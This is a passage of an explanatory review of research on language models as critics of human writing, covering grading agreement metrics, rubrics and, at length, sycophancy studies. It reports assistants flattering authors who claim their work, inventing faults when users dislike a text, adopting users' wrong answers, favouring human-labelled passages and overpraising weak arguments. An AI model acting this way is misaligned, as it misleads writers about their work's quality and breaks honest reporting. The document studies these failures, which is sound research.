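# How accurate and candid language models are as critics of human writing, and what stated criteria change

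## What makes a critique reliable, and how researchers measure it

People often ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to critique their writing. Students ask for critiques of essays before they hand them in, novelists of chapters, and scientists of papers they are about to submit. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite national surveys in which 92% of British undergraduates used generative AI and 88% had used it in preparing assessed work. University staff have begun to try the same models for marking. A critique is a judgment of a piece of work, given as comments, a score or both. A model's critique may be wrong, and the model may shift it towards what the author seems to want, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. A common remedy is to state the standards of judgment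 in the prompt, the written request given to the model.

Suppose a student drafts an opinion piece arguing that her city should make its buses free. Her best evidence is a town where ridership rose after fares ended, and she concludes that car traffic there must have fallen. But the new riders may be people who used to walk. She gives the draft to a model and asks, "What do you think of this?" The model praises the lively opening and suggests that a little more data could make the case stronger. She then starts a new conversation and names three criteria: whether the claim is precise, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the piece answers the best objection. This time the model points out that the rise in ridership doesn't show that traffic fell.

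The criteria may have helped, but one comparison is not enough to tell. The model may have missed the bad inference until the word "evidence" directed it there. It may instead have noticed the fault both times but, under the open-ended prompt, reduced it to a remark about more data. Or the open-ended prompt might have turned up the fault on a second try.

### Accuracy, candour and consistency

These explanations correspond to separate properties. Accuracy is how closely a critique matches the work's real strengths and faults. Candour is whether the model states the faults it can detect, without downplaying or exaggerating them, whatever the author hopes to hear. Consistency is whether the model gives the same verdict when the same request about the same text is repeated.

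Consistency is the easiest to test because it needs no outside judge, but it is easy to overrate for the same reason. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, points out that a grader can be consistent simply by repeating its own mistakes. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured such a case with two small 2024 models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model scored 300 machine-written answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and LLaMA's scores ran 23 points too high.

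Other models are less consistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three open-weight models which of two chatbot conversations was better. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict across three runs only 61.3% of the time. Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 165 undergraduate assignments five times each, and the marks barely changed. They had set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. This makes results more repeatable but does little for accuracy. When Haldar and Hockenmaier switched randomness off for a related task, Qwen 3's accuracy barely changed (79.2% against 79.4%), while a majority vote over three ordinary runs raised it slightly, to 80.6%.

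Candour is harder to measure because it depends on what the model could have said. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites several studies of models' internal computations, which report that a model that has given in to the user often still represents the correct answer internally. Someone without access to those computations can compare the model's responses to two kinds of request. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, distinguishes asking a model for a review from asking it outright to find errors. If the model leaves a student's bad inference out of its general feedback but names it when asked for errors, it was at least able to detect the fault. This doesn't prove that it softened its feedback, since the direct question also tells the model what to look for.

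A model can also soften a critique without saying anything false. *Beacon* (2025), a test of sycophancy, calls replies "hedged sycophancy" when they use cautious or ambiguous wording to avoid open disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) objects to the usual practice of labeling each reply only by whether the model pushed back, because the label ignores where the correction appears, how the model phrases it and how often it comes up. A reply that mentions the bus fallacy after five paragraphs of compliments would count as pushback, even though an author could easily miss it.

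### Three yardsticks and their weaknesses

To check a critique against the real faults of a work, researchers need to know what those faults are. They mostly rely on expert ratings, faults they planted themselves, or pairs of texts that differ only in a cue about the author.

Expert ratings are the usual choice for essays, but experts disagree. In older figures for British psychology degrees, collected by Corsi and colleagues, the correlation between two markers of the same work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory courses. Judges of short stories and reviewers of research papers also disagree. So a model whose marks correlate at 0.6 with one marker's may be doing about as well as a colleague would, and the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is the marker's error. Ratings also depend on who gives them. In data that Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalysed, experts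 and paid crowd workers who rated the same summaries barely agreed.

Even when a model's marks closely match human marks, the reasons behind them may differ. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the assignments, nearly all of them linguistic, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features and the models' combined marks with twenty, so the models may have been rewarding polish that the human markers discounted.

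Researchers can avoid disputes over taste by planting known errors in a paper and counting how many a critic catches. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* that this method is needed because a real paper comes with no record of which comments on it would be correct. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The catch rate depends heavily on who plants the errors and how well they hide them. Litvak's first set was too easy to reveal differences between the systems.

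A catch rate also leaves out false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments to catch 66 of Litvak's errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 to catch 52, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) addresses this by running clean papers alongside the altered ones. An inserted error may also fit poorly with the text around it, so a model might notice the poor fit and get credit for catching the error. When Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, asked people to read 50 of their planted contradictions, the readers judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. The method also suits definite mistakes better than qualities such as dullness, which researchers can't insert into a story and be sure are there.

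Cue pairs test whether an irrelevant detail changes the critique. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) generated feedback on 600 school essays, changing only the description of the student. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) varied gender cues by swapping words in the essay or describing the author in the prompt. It also compared two sets of feedback on the same essays with identical information, because replies vary somewhat anyway and only a difference beyond that baseline counts. Cue pairs cannot show which of the two critiques is right, and a model that flatters every author equally passes the test.

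### What the agreement numbers mean

Once a study has human scores and model scores for the same works, it still has to compare them, and the common measures can give opposite answers. Four of them matter most here:

- Score inflation is the model's average score minus the human average. A negative value means that the model marks too low.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's score and the human score for each work, ignoring direction.
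- Rank correlation compares the two orderings from worst to best. It runs from -1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
- Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each score.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who each apply the same one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. Among human judges of chatbot conversations, the same researchers found raw agreement of 0.827 but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. Alpha corrects for chance and can be used with several raters and missing scores.

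For essays the standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and also takes account of how far apart two scores are. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) gives the weight for a disagreement between marks *i* and *j* on a scale with *N* marks:

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

The formula squares the gap between scores, so the penalty for a two-point miss is four times the penalty for a one-point miss, and the penalty for a three-point miss is nine times as large. Larger misses are weighted more heavily because confusing a 4 with a 5 is ordinary marking noise, whereas confusing a 2 with a 5 means the grader has misjudged the essay. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty expected if the same scores were paired at random.

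An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Human markers give five essays scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Model A gives them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Model B gives them 4, 5, 3, 4 and 4.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score inflation | 2 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 1.6 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | about -0.22 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.50 | about -0.17 |

Model B has exactly the right average and the smaller error, but it is worse at judging which essay is better. Of the ten possible pairs of essays, Model A orders all ten correctly, while Model B orders three correctly, reverses four and ties three. Subtracting two points from every score would make Model A perfect, but no such adjustment would correct Model B. Kappa is higher for Model A, but it still penalises the model's generous scoring, and 0.50 counts as only "moderate" on the bands that *Beyond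 Holistic Scores* (2026) uses. The same paper cautions that kappa varies with the spread of scores and the design of the scale, and that the squared penalty need not match what the rubric's levels mean. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) therefore also reports the share of scores that fall within one point of each other. On that measure, Model B would score 40% and Model A 0%.

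Real models can behave somewhat like Model A. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded the same submissions and differed considerably in the level of their scores, yet the marks of six of them correlated at 0.78 to 0.99. Averages can also hide larger errors in practice. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested marked 0.8 to 4.2 points too low on average, out of 100, but their combined marks were 11.6 points too high for work that humans had placed below 50 and 11.9 too low for first-class work. Some of this narrowing is a statistical effect, since an extreme human mark is more likely to contain an error of its own. However, the models' marks were also much less spread out than the human ones. Compared with adding a constant to Claude's marks, stretching them to match the human spread raised its kappa from 0.459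 to 0.491 but also raised its average error from 6.71 points to 7.58, so the better adjustment depends on what the marks are for.

This makes a single figure for "agreement" hard to interpret. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and found weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. Some of those studies reported only their best result.

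### Four things that people call "giving criteria"

Criteria are standards of judgment that the prompt states before the model writes its critique, and a rubric is a written set of them. In practice, the term "stated criteria" covers instructions with quite different purposes.

Naming dimensions tells the model what to look at. When the student asked about claim, evidence and objection, those names could direct the model to the faulty inference. But she did not say how strong the evidence had to be, which left open how much the fault mattered.

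A rubric can describe what earns each score, such as a 2 for a text that offers no evidence for its main claim and a 4 for one whose evidence supports only part of it. These descriptions tie the scores to something other than the model's own scoring habits. Tiwari's prompt named the dimensions and described every 20-point band, but the two small models still matched the human raters poorly, so even a full rubric does not guarantee reliable scores if the model cannot apply it.

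Supplying examples means showing the model pieces of writing with the scores they received. Examples might convey what a definition leaves out. Corsi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4 came close to matching human raters on short second-language essays only after it received scored samples. But examples may not help with every concept. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model could pass about 1,200 concepts to another. Definitions and explanations worked for local patterns, such as a joke that ends in surprise. For concepts such as "comic voice", even examples helped little, although people agreed moderately well or better on most of the concepts that gave the models trouble. The experiment tested transfer between models, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when a teacher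 writes a rubric.

Telling the model to be strict adds no information about quality. In one prompt tested on research papers, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026, *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*) told the model to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about a point. In the five-essay example, an instruction that took two points off every score would reduce Model A's error to zero and raise Model B's from 1.6 to 2. Neither model's ranking would change, so Model B would still rate the second-worst essay above the best one.

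## Feedback that changes with what the author says about the work

The student may tell a model that she wrote the bus essay or that she is proud of it. Neither remark affects whether higher ridership shows that traffic fell, so a candid critic would report the same faults either way. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether assistants' feedback stays the same despite such remarks, and later studies still use their method.

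The researchers asked five assistants of the time (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B) to comment on solutions to mathematics problems, 300 short arguments and 400 poems. Language models had written the arguments and the poems. For the arguments, the researchers had told GPT-3.5 Turbo to hide a logical error in each paragraph, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation.

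The researchers first asked each assistant to comment on a text, using a neutral request. They then repeated the request with one extra sentence, in which the user said they really liked the text, had written it, really disliked it or had not written it. GPT-4 compared each new comment with the first one and picked the more positive.

The resulting measure is called feedback positivity. A figure of 85% for "I wrote the poem" means that the comment given with that cue was more positive than the neutral comment in 85 of 100 cases. Because comments vary between attempts, a cue with no effect would give a figure near 50%. The measure counts how often the feedback became more positive, not by how much, so one extra compliment counts the same as a reversed verdict. For an overall sycophancy score, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the positivity under the two unfavourable cues from the positivity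 under the two favourable ones.

All five assistants were frequently more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. This bias appeared for mathematical solutions, which are right or wrong, as well as for poems.

In one pair of replies, Claude 2 assessed an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight mixes all the visible colours. It told a user who disliked the argument that it rested on a "flawed premise" and that sunlight is not a true mix. It told a user who liked the argument that the same premise was accurate. Sunlight does contain all the visible colours, so in this case the user's dislike led the model to invent a fault.

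GPT-4 compared the comments only for positivity, so the scores don't show whether an assistant that became more positive about an argument also stopped mentioning the error hidden in it. They also don't show whether the neutral comment was already too generous, which is a limit of any comparison between feedback with and without a cue from the author.

### Why training might reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues proposed that one cause is how companies train assistants. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model or reward model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score replies nobody has rated. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant until its replies earn high scores. If the raters tend to prefer agreeable replies, the preference model will learn that tendency, and training the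 assistant on its scores may strengthen it.

To check the raters' part in this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public collection of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 qualities, such as how truthful they were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each quality counted:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

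Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of quality *i*, -1 if reply B has more and 0 if they tie. The weight $\alpha_i$ comes from the data, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. This simple model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single quality moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthfulness.

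Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found an even weaker lean in three such collections. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in votes from the Chatbot Arena website and 1.5 in a collection from raters in five countries. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

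Much of this preference was also justified. When users made valid claims about their own actions or work, raters in the first collection rightly favoured the more agreeable reply, by 15.1 points. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the five-country raters slightly disfavoured it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the claim that raters generally reward flattery is too broad. They add that a model could still learn from many cases of deserved agreement that agreement is generally rewarded.

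Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, then used the preference model behind Claude 2 to score replies that endorsed or corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the endorsements were persuasive texts picked from 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsements, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, the comparison tested whether they could spot a convincing falsehood and doesn't show whether people prefer replies that agree with them.

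Optimising against the preference model has mixed effects on sycophancy. Sampling several replies and keeping the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest made feedback on arguments more sycophantic, but it made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. Sycophancy in feedback also increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some was present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

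Evidence from outside Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, supports this for feedback in particular. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) repeated the selection test on 300 poems with an openly available assistant and reward model. The gap between feedback on "liked" and "disliked" poems widened as they selected harder. It narrowed when they subtracted a penalty for signs of sycophancy inside the reward model and selected by the adjusted score. Since only the reward had changed, this is good evidence that the reward can drive the behaviour.

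Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, traced a related effect through the training of four open models, using everyday choices such as what to name a cat. Stating a preference ("I've settled on Luna") raised agreement more after the later stages of training than before them. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect grew from 19 to 42 points in the stage that trains directly on preferred and rejected replies. The weakest part of the proposed cause is therefore its first claim, that raters generally like to see users flattered.

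A public failure in 2025 fits the account. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

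Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and users in a trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so the episode cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

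OpenAI also reports that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found something similar across 14 models, where placing a matching profile of the user just before a message raised the rate of undeserved agreement by 6.97 points. A writer whose assistant keeps such a profile may be giving it cues without typing them.

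### When the answer itself changes

A warmer tone would matter less if the substance of the critique stayed the same. Changes in substance are easiest to check on questions with known answers. Sharma and colleagues found that when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, models' accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) reports a larger test of five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in subjects from history to law. The model saw only the question in the control condition. In the other conditions, an imaginary student first asked "Is it...?" about one option or named two options that seemed likely.

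With GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned only wrong answers and rose by almost as much when the student suggested the right one. Accuracy changed much less with the full-size models. The gap between the most helpful and most harmful suggestions was about 30 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 8 for GPT-4o. Suggestions affected GPT-4.1 more than the older GPT-4o.

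Most of the changed answers moved to an option the student had named. GPT-4.1-nano switched to a named option in 18.8% of cases, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option a probability of 63.7% in the control condition. After the student asked about a wrong option, the probability of the correct option fell to 1% and that of the wrong one rose to 98.9%.

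These students were only asking, and didn't claim to know the answer or show any attachment to it. An author who asks "Does my ridership figure show that traffic fell?" could therefore push a small model towards yes without meaning to. But Arvin's models had to reply with a single letter and couldn't reason or explain a doubt, so the percentages may not apply to written critiques.

### The same text under another author's name

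Researchers can also separate the cue from the work by keeping the text fixed and changing who supposedly wrote it. Haverals and Martin (2026) did this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write a rival version of each of 30 retellings. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose the passage that better matched the named style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the human and AI labels swapped.

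| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The models had no overall preference without labels, but when the passages were labelled they favoured whichever one was presented as human-written. This effect was about two and a half times as large as in people. Queneau's fame could have explained some of it, so the researchers also tried plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and credited the AI passages to "an award-winning AI", but the effect stayed about the same size.

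Other label effects are small. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no source and once with each of nine stated sources, such as a person, a person from France or a particular AI model. Average agreement was generally above 90% without a source and stayed high under most labels.

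The main exception was "a person from China". This label lowered agreement most in DeepSeek Reasoner, by 6.18 points overall. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.43 points for DeepSeek Reasoner and 14.22 for xAI's Grok 2, but only 2.64 for OpenAI's o3-mini. In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese author should be expected to support Beijing's position, so it was judging whether the statement fit the author.

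The two experiments also used different kinds of judgment, which may explain some of the difference in effect size. Haverals and Martin made judges choose between passages that were close in quality, where a slight bias can reverse the choice. Germani and Spitale collected ratings near the top of a scale, where the same bias might lower a rating by a point or two. A stray label may therefore affect a model's answer more when an author asks it to pick the better of two drafts than when the author asks for a score, though no one has compared the two formats on the same texts and labels.

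### Whether people would call it flattery

Much of this research relies on one model to judge another. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy, even though the term means behaviour aimed at winning human approval. They suggest that researchers who have not asked people should use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

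The worry has some basis. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers rewrote human-written replies so that each began by showing that the writer had listened. An automated test for social sycophancy then flagged almost every rewrite as validating or more positive. But a reviewer can acknowledge what an essay is trying to do and still explain why it fails. GPT-4's comparisons in the original feedback test have the same weakness, because a gentler comment may contain every criticism in the harsher one.

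Model judges agree reasonably well with people in studies that have compared them. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), models' ratings of sycophancy correlated at 0.56 with human ratings, and the human ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other. The 0.56 probably overstates the agreement, because the human raters were two researchers who had also picked the rating prompt that agreed with people best. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their grader a clearer task, deciding whether a reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. It agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 replies, but these labellers were co-authors of the paper rather than people receiving feedback on their own work.

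Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did ask users. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no added instruction, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two with either a mild or a strong instruction to agree and validate. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. In the other, 198 people each drafted two complaint emails and got at least two rounds of feedback on each email.

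Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although its instructions told it to stay respectful. They did not rate the two flattering versions significantly differently from the ordinary one. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either, but GPT-5.6 Sol graded them from 0 to 5, and better advice may make little difference to a simple complaint.

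The users noticed when warmth was missing but gave no sign of noticing when it was excessive, so people's impressions are a poor way to detect lost candour. Batzner and colleagues are right that a rise in positivity alone does not prove flattery. But if a model stops mentioning the bad inference once the student says she wrote the essay, its critique has become less candid, whether or not she feels flattered.

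### Removing the cue, or fixing the criteria

The simplest protection would be for an author to ask for an assessment without saying who wrote the text. Pretending that someone else wrote it may only replace one cue with another, since Sharma and colleagues included "I did not write" among the cues meant to suggest that the user dislikes the text.

Putting an opinion in the third person seems to reduce sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compares a user's opinion stated in the first person with the same opinion attributed to someone else, such as a professor. According to the summary in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the first-person version produced more sycophancy. The user's stated level of expertise made almost no difference.

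Neutral wording is hard to find, however. Parikh put 20 everyday choices to 106 models and changed only the phrasing. Adding "right?" to a suggestion lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average compared with one neutral question, by 1.4 compared with another and by 17 compared with a third. The same model can therefore appear to resist suggestions or to treat them evenly, depending on which question is the baseline. The choice of baseline could also affect feedback scores that measure change from a neutral request. Sounding unsure does not prevent models from agreeing either, since under the first wording they agreed 27.3 points more often with "maybe?" than with "right?".

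An author could instead tell the model not to flatter. When users in Naveed and Fain's tests repeatedly pressed GPT-5.4-mini to give up its answers to factual questions, it was right 81.9% of the time with the accuracy-first instruction and 59.6% without it. But *SWAY* (2026), a study of six models on moral judgments, preferences and debates, reports that explicitly telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it more so. Like an order to be strict, such an instruction also gives the model no criteria for good writing.

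No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether stated criteria keep a model's feedback candid regardless of what the author says about the work. A test would use the same drafts, with known faults, under four prompts: an open-ended prompt and one with criteria, each with and without "I wrote this". If that claim raised the average score by one point under the open-ended prompt but by only 0.2 points with criteria, the criteria would have removed most of its effect. If the criteria lowered every score by a point but the claim still added one point, they would have made the model stricter but no more candid. An experiment that compared the open-ended prompt with the criteria prompt without varying the claim could not distinguish these outcomes.

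The nearest evidence comes from Haverals and Martin, whose judges all had the same criterion, how well the text matched a named style. The models' judgments still shifted by 34.3 points when the labels changed, so naming a criterion does not by itself cancel the effect of a cue about the author. The experiment had no condition without the criterion, so we don't know whether the shift would have been larger without it. Judging whether a text matches a style also depends more on taste than judging whether evidence supports a claim.

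The content of the criteria probably also matters. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's preference model selected less sycophantic replies when they put a request for truthful answers before the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the opposite effect with criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a judge that used these criteria, and compared it with a version trained on scores from a judge that de-emphasized the same values. After 1,000 training steps, the first version's rate of undeserved agreement was 2.95 points higher. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

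## Praise compared with what the work deserves

To detect a model that overpraises everyone, researchers have to estimate how much praise each piece of work deserved, because they can't find such a model by comparing feedback with and without "I wrote this". *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make this estimate, called SyPr.

The researchers start from the idea that the same compliment can be fair or excessive depending on who receives it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 congratulated two users they had invented, a five-year-old and an engineer, on solving simple arithmetic problems, and they considered the praise excessive only for the engineer. The model also told a third invented user, a therapist who had offered a shallow moral argument, that few people would arrive at so nuanced an answer. The researchers define praise as a positive evaluation of the user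 or the user's work, which includes "That's correct" as the weakest kind but excludes "I understand why you feel that way."

### From observed praise to excess praise

The researchers first measure how much praise a reply contains. A language model classifies each sentence as praising the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You approached that very carefully"), the outcome ("That's a strong argument") or nothing. It also rates the strength of any praise on a seven-step scale, and the researchers convert each rating to a number between 0 and 1. The observed praise, $P_t$, is the sum of these numbers for each target *t* (person, process or outcome).

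The second step estimates how much praise the situation warranted. It uses the quality of the contribution, *V*, and the quality one would expect from that person, *E*, both from 0 to 1. A right answer to an exam question has a quality of 1 and a wrong answer 0, while a moral argument gets its score on an existing rubric. Warranted praise depends on the gap between the two:

$$W_t = \alpha_t\,\sigma\big(\beta_{t0} + \beta_{t\Delta}(V - E)\big)$$

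Warranted praise rises as people exceed expectations but never passes the ceiling $\alpha_t$, because $\sigma$ stays between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the constants to their own judgments of which replies overpraised. They got the same values for all three targets: 3.22 for the ceiling, -1.34 for the starting point and 4.23 for the effect of the gap.

The last step subtracts warranted praise from observed praise, ignores any shortfall and adds up the three targets, each with a fitted weight $\lambda_t$:

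$$\text{SyPr} = \sum_t \lambda_t \max(0,\ P_t - W_t)$$

In an invented example, the bus essay has a quality of 0.4. If a university student wrote it and we expected 0.7, it falls short by 0.3, and the fitted curve allows 0.22 of each kind of praise. If a 12-year-old wrote it and we expected 0.2, it exceeds expectations by 0.2, and the curve allows 1.22, but both writers receive the same reply.

| Target of the praise | Observed | Excess for the student | Excess for the 12-year-old |
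|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Process | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Outcome | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Sum, with all weights set to 1 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0 |

The essay contains the same bad inference in both cases, so if the model called the argument strong, it was wrong both times, even though the score for the 12-year-old is 0. In the fitted formula, quality matters only relative to expectations. A superb essay from someone who always writes superbly warrants 0.67 of each kind of praise, and so does a poor essay from someone who always writes poorly. This formula may suit a teacher who wants to encourage a beginner, but an author deciding whether to submit a paper needs to know how good it is by the journal's standards.

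### How often models overpraise

The researchers built 13,200 test messages from 20 scenarios in each of six areas. Three areas had right answers: school arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in economics and chemistry. The others were moral reasoning and two collections of empty statements written to sound profound, one philosophical ("Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena") and one corporate. The contributions varied in quality, and the users ranged from a five-year-old to professors. Half the messages ended with "What do you think?"

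Two of the researchers read 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and marked whether the praise was excessive, agreeing well (kappa 0.742). They then recruited two American schoolteachers with more than 30 years of classroom experience and gave them a definition of praise but no training in the method. The teachers' kappa was 0.581 with each other and averaged 0.454 with the researchers. People can evidently recognise excessive praise without training, but they disagree about how much praise is excessive.

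The researchers then applied the measure to all the test messages.

| Model | Any praise | Excessive praise | Excessive, no question asked | Excessive, after "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

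Qwen and DeepSeek overpraised about twice as often as GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. It is less certain which of the latter two overpraised more. Among the replies that the researchers labelled by hand, 18.6% of Sonnet's and 17.0% of GPT-5.4's contained excessive praise, a difference well within the margin of error.

The last two columns matter most for people who ask for feedback, since "What do you think?" is almost exactly what the student asked about her essay. Adding the question increased excessive praise in all four models, although the contributions were the same. The size of the increase for GPT-5.4 is doubtful, because its two rates average about 11%, not the 15.1% reported overall. The other models' figures are consistent. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that models may treat the question as a request for reassurance, but they didn't test this. More frequent praise doesn't fully explain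 the increase, since Sonnet 4.6 praised slightly less often after the question but still overpraised more.

Most of the excessive praise was for the outcome. This is the most harmful kind in a critique, because an author can dismiss "You're brilliant" but may not fix a weak argument after reading that it is strong. Praise for insight, such as calling an idea nuanced or profound, was the most common type and the most often excessive. Depending on the model, it appeared in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies and was excessive in 17.2% to 43.0%. Praise for achievement, such as solving a problem, was excessive in only 4.2% to 5.0%.

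The models also varied their praise too little. In the tenth of cases that warranted least praise, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 0.43 when the formula allowed 0.04. In the tenth that warranted most, it gave 1.87 when the formula allowed 8.12. The labels recorded only whether there was too much praise, so they provide little evidence of how much an outstanding contribution should get. The second gap therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 gave excellent work too little praise.

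### Whether a missing answer key explains the flattery

Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. GPT-5.4 overpraised in 53.9% of its replies about moral reasoning, and DeepSeek in 67.7%. One explanation is that models overpraise less when they can check the user's answer against a correct one, whereas nobody can prove that a moral argument isn't "nuanced". If so, models would be especially likely to overpraise essays and stories.

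Part of the contrast comes from the measure. If a user expected to score 0.5 answers an economics question correctly, the answer's quality is 1 and the formula allows 2.2 of outcome praise, which would take at least three praising sentences to exceed. If the same user offers a moral argument of quality 0.5, the formula allows only 0.67. Praise also adds up over a long reply, while the allowance stays the same.

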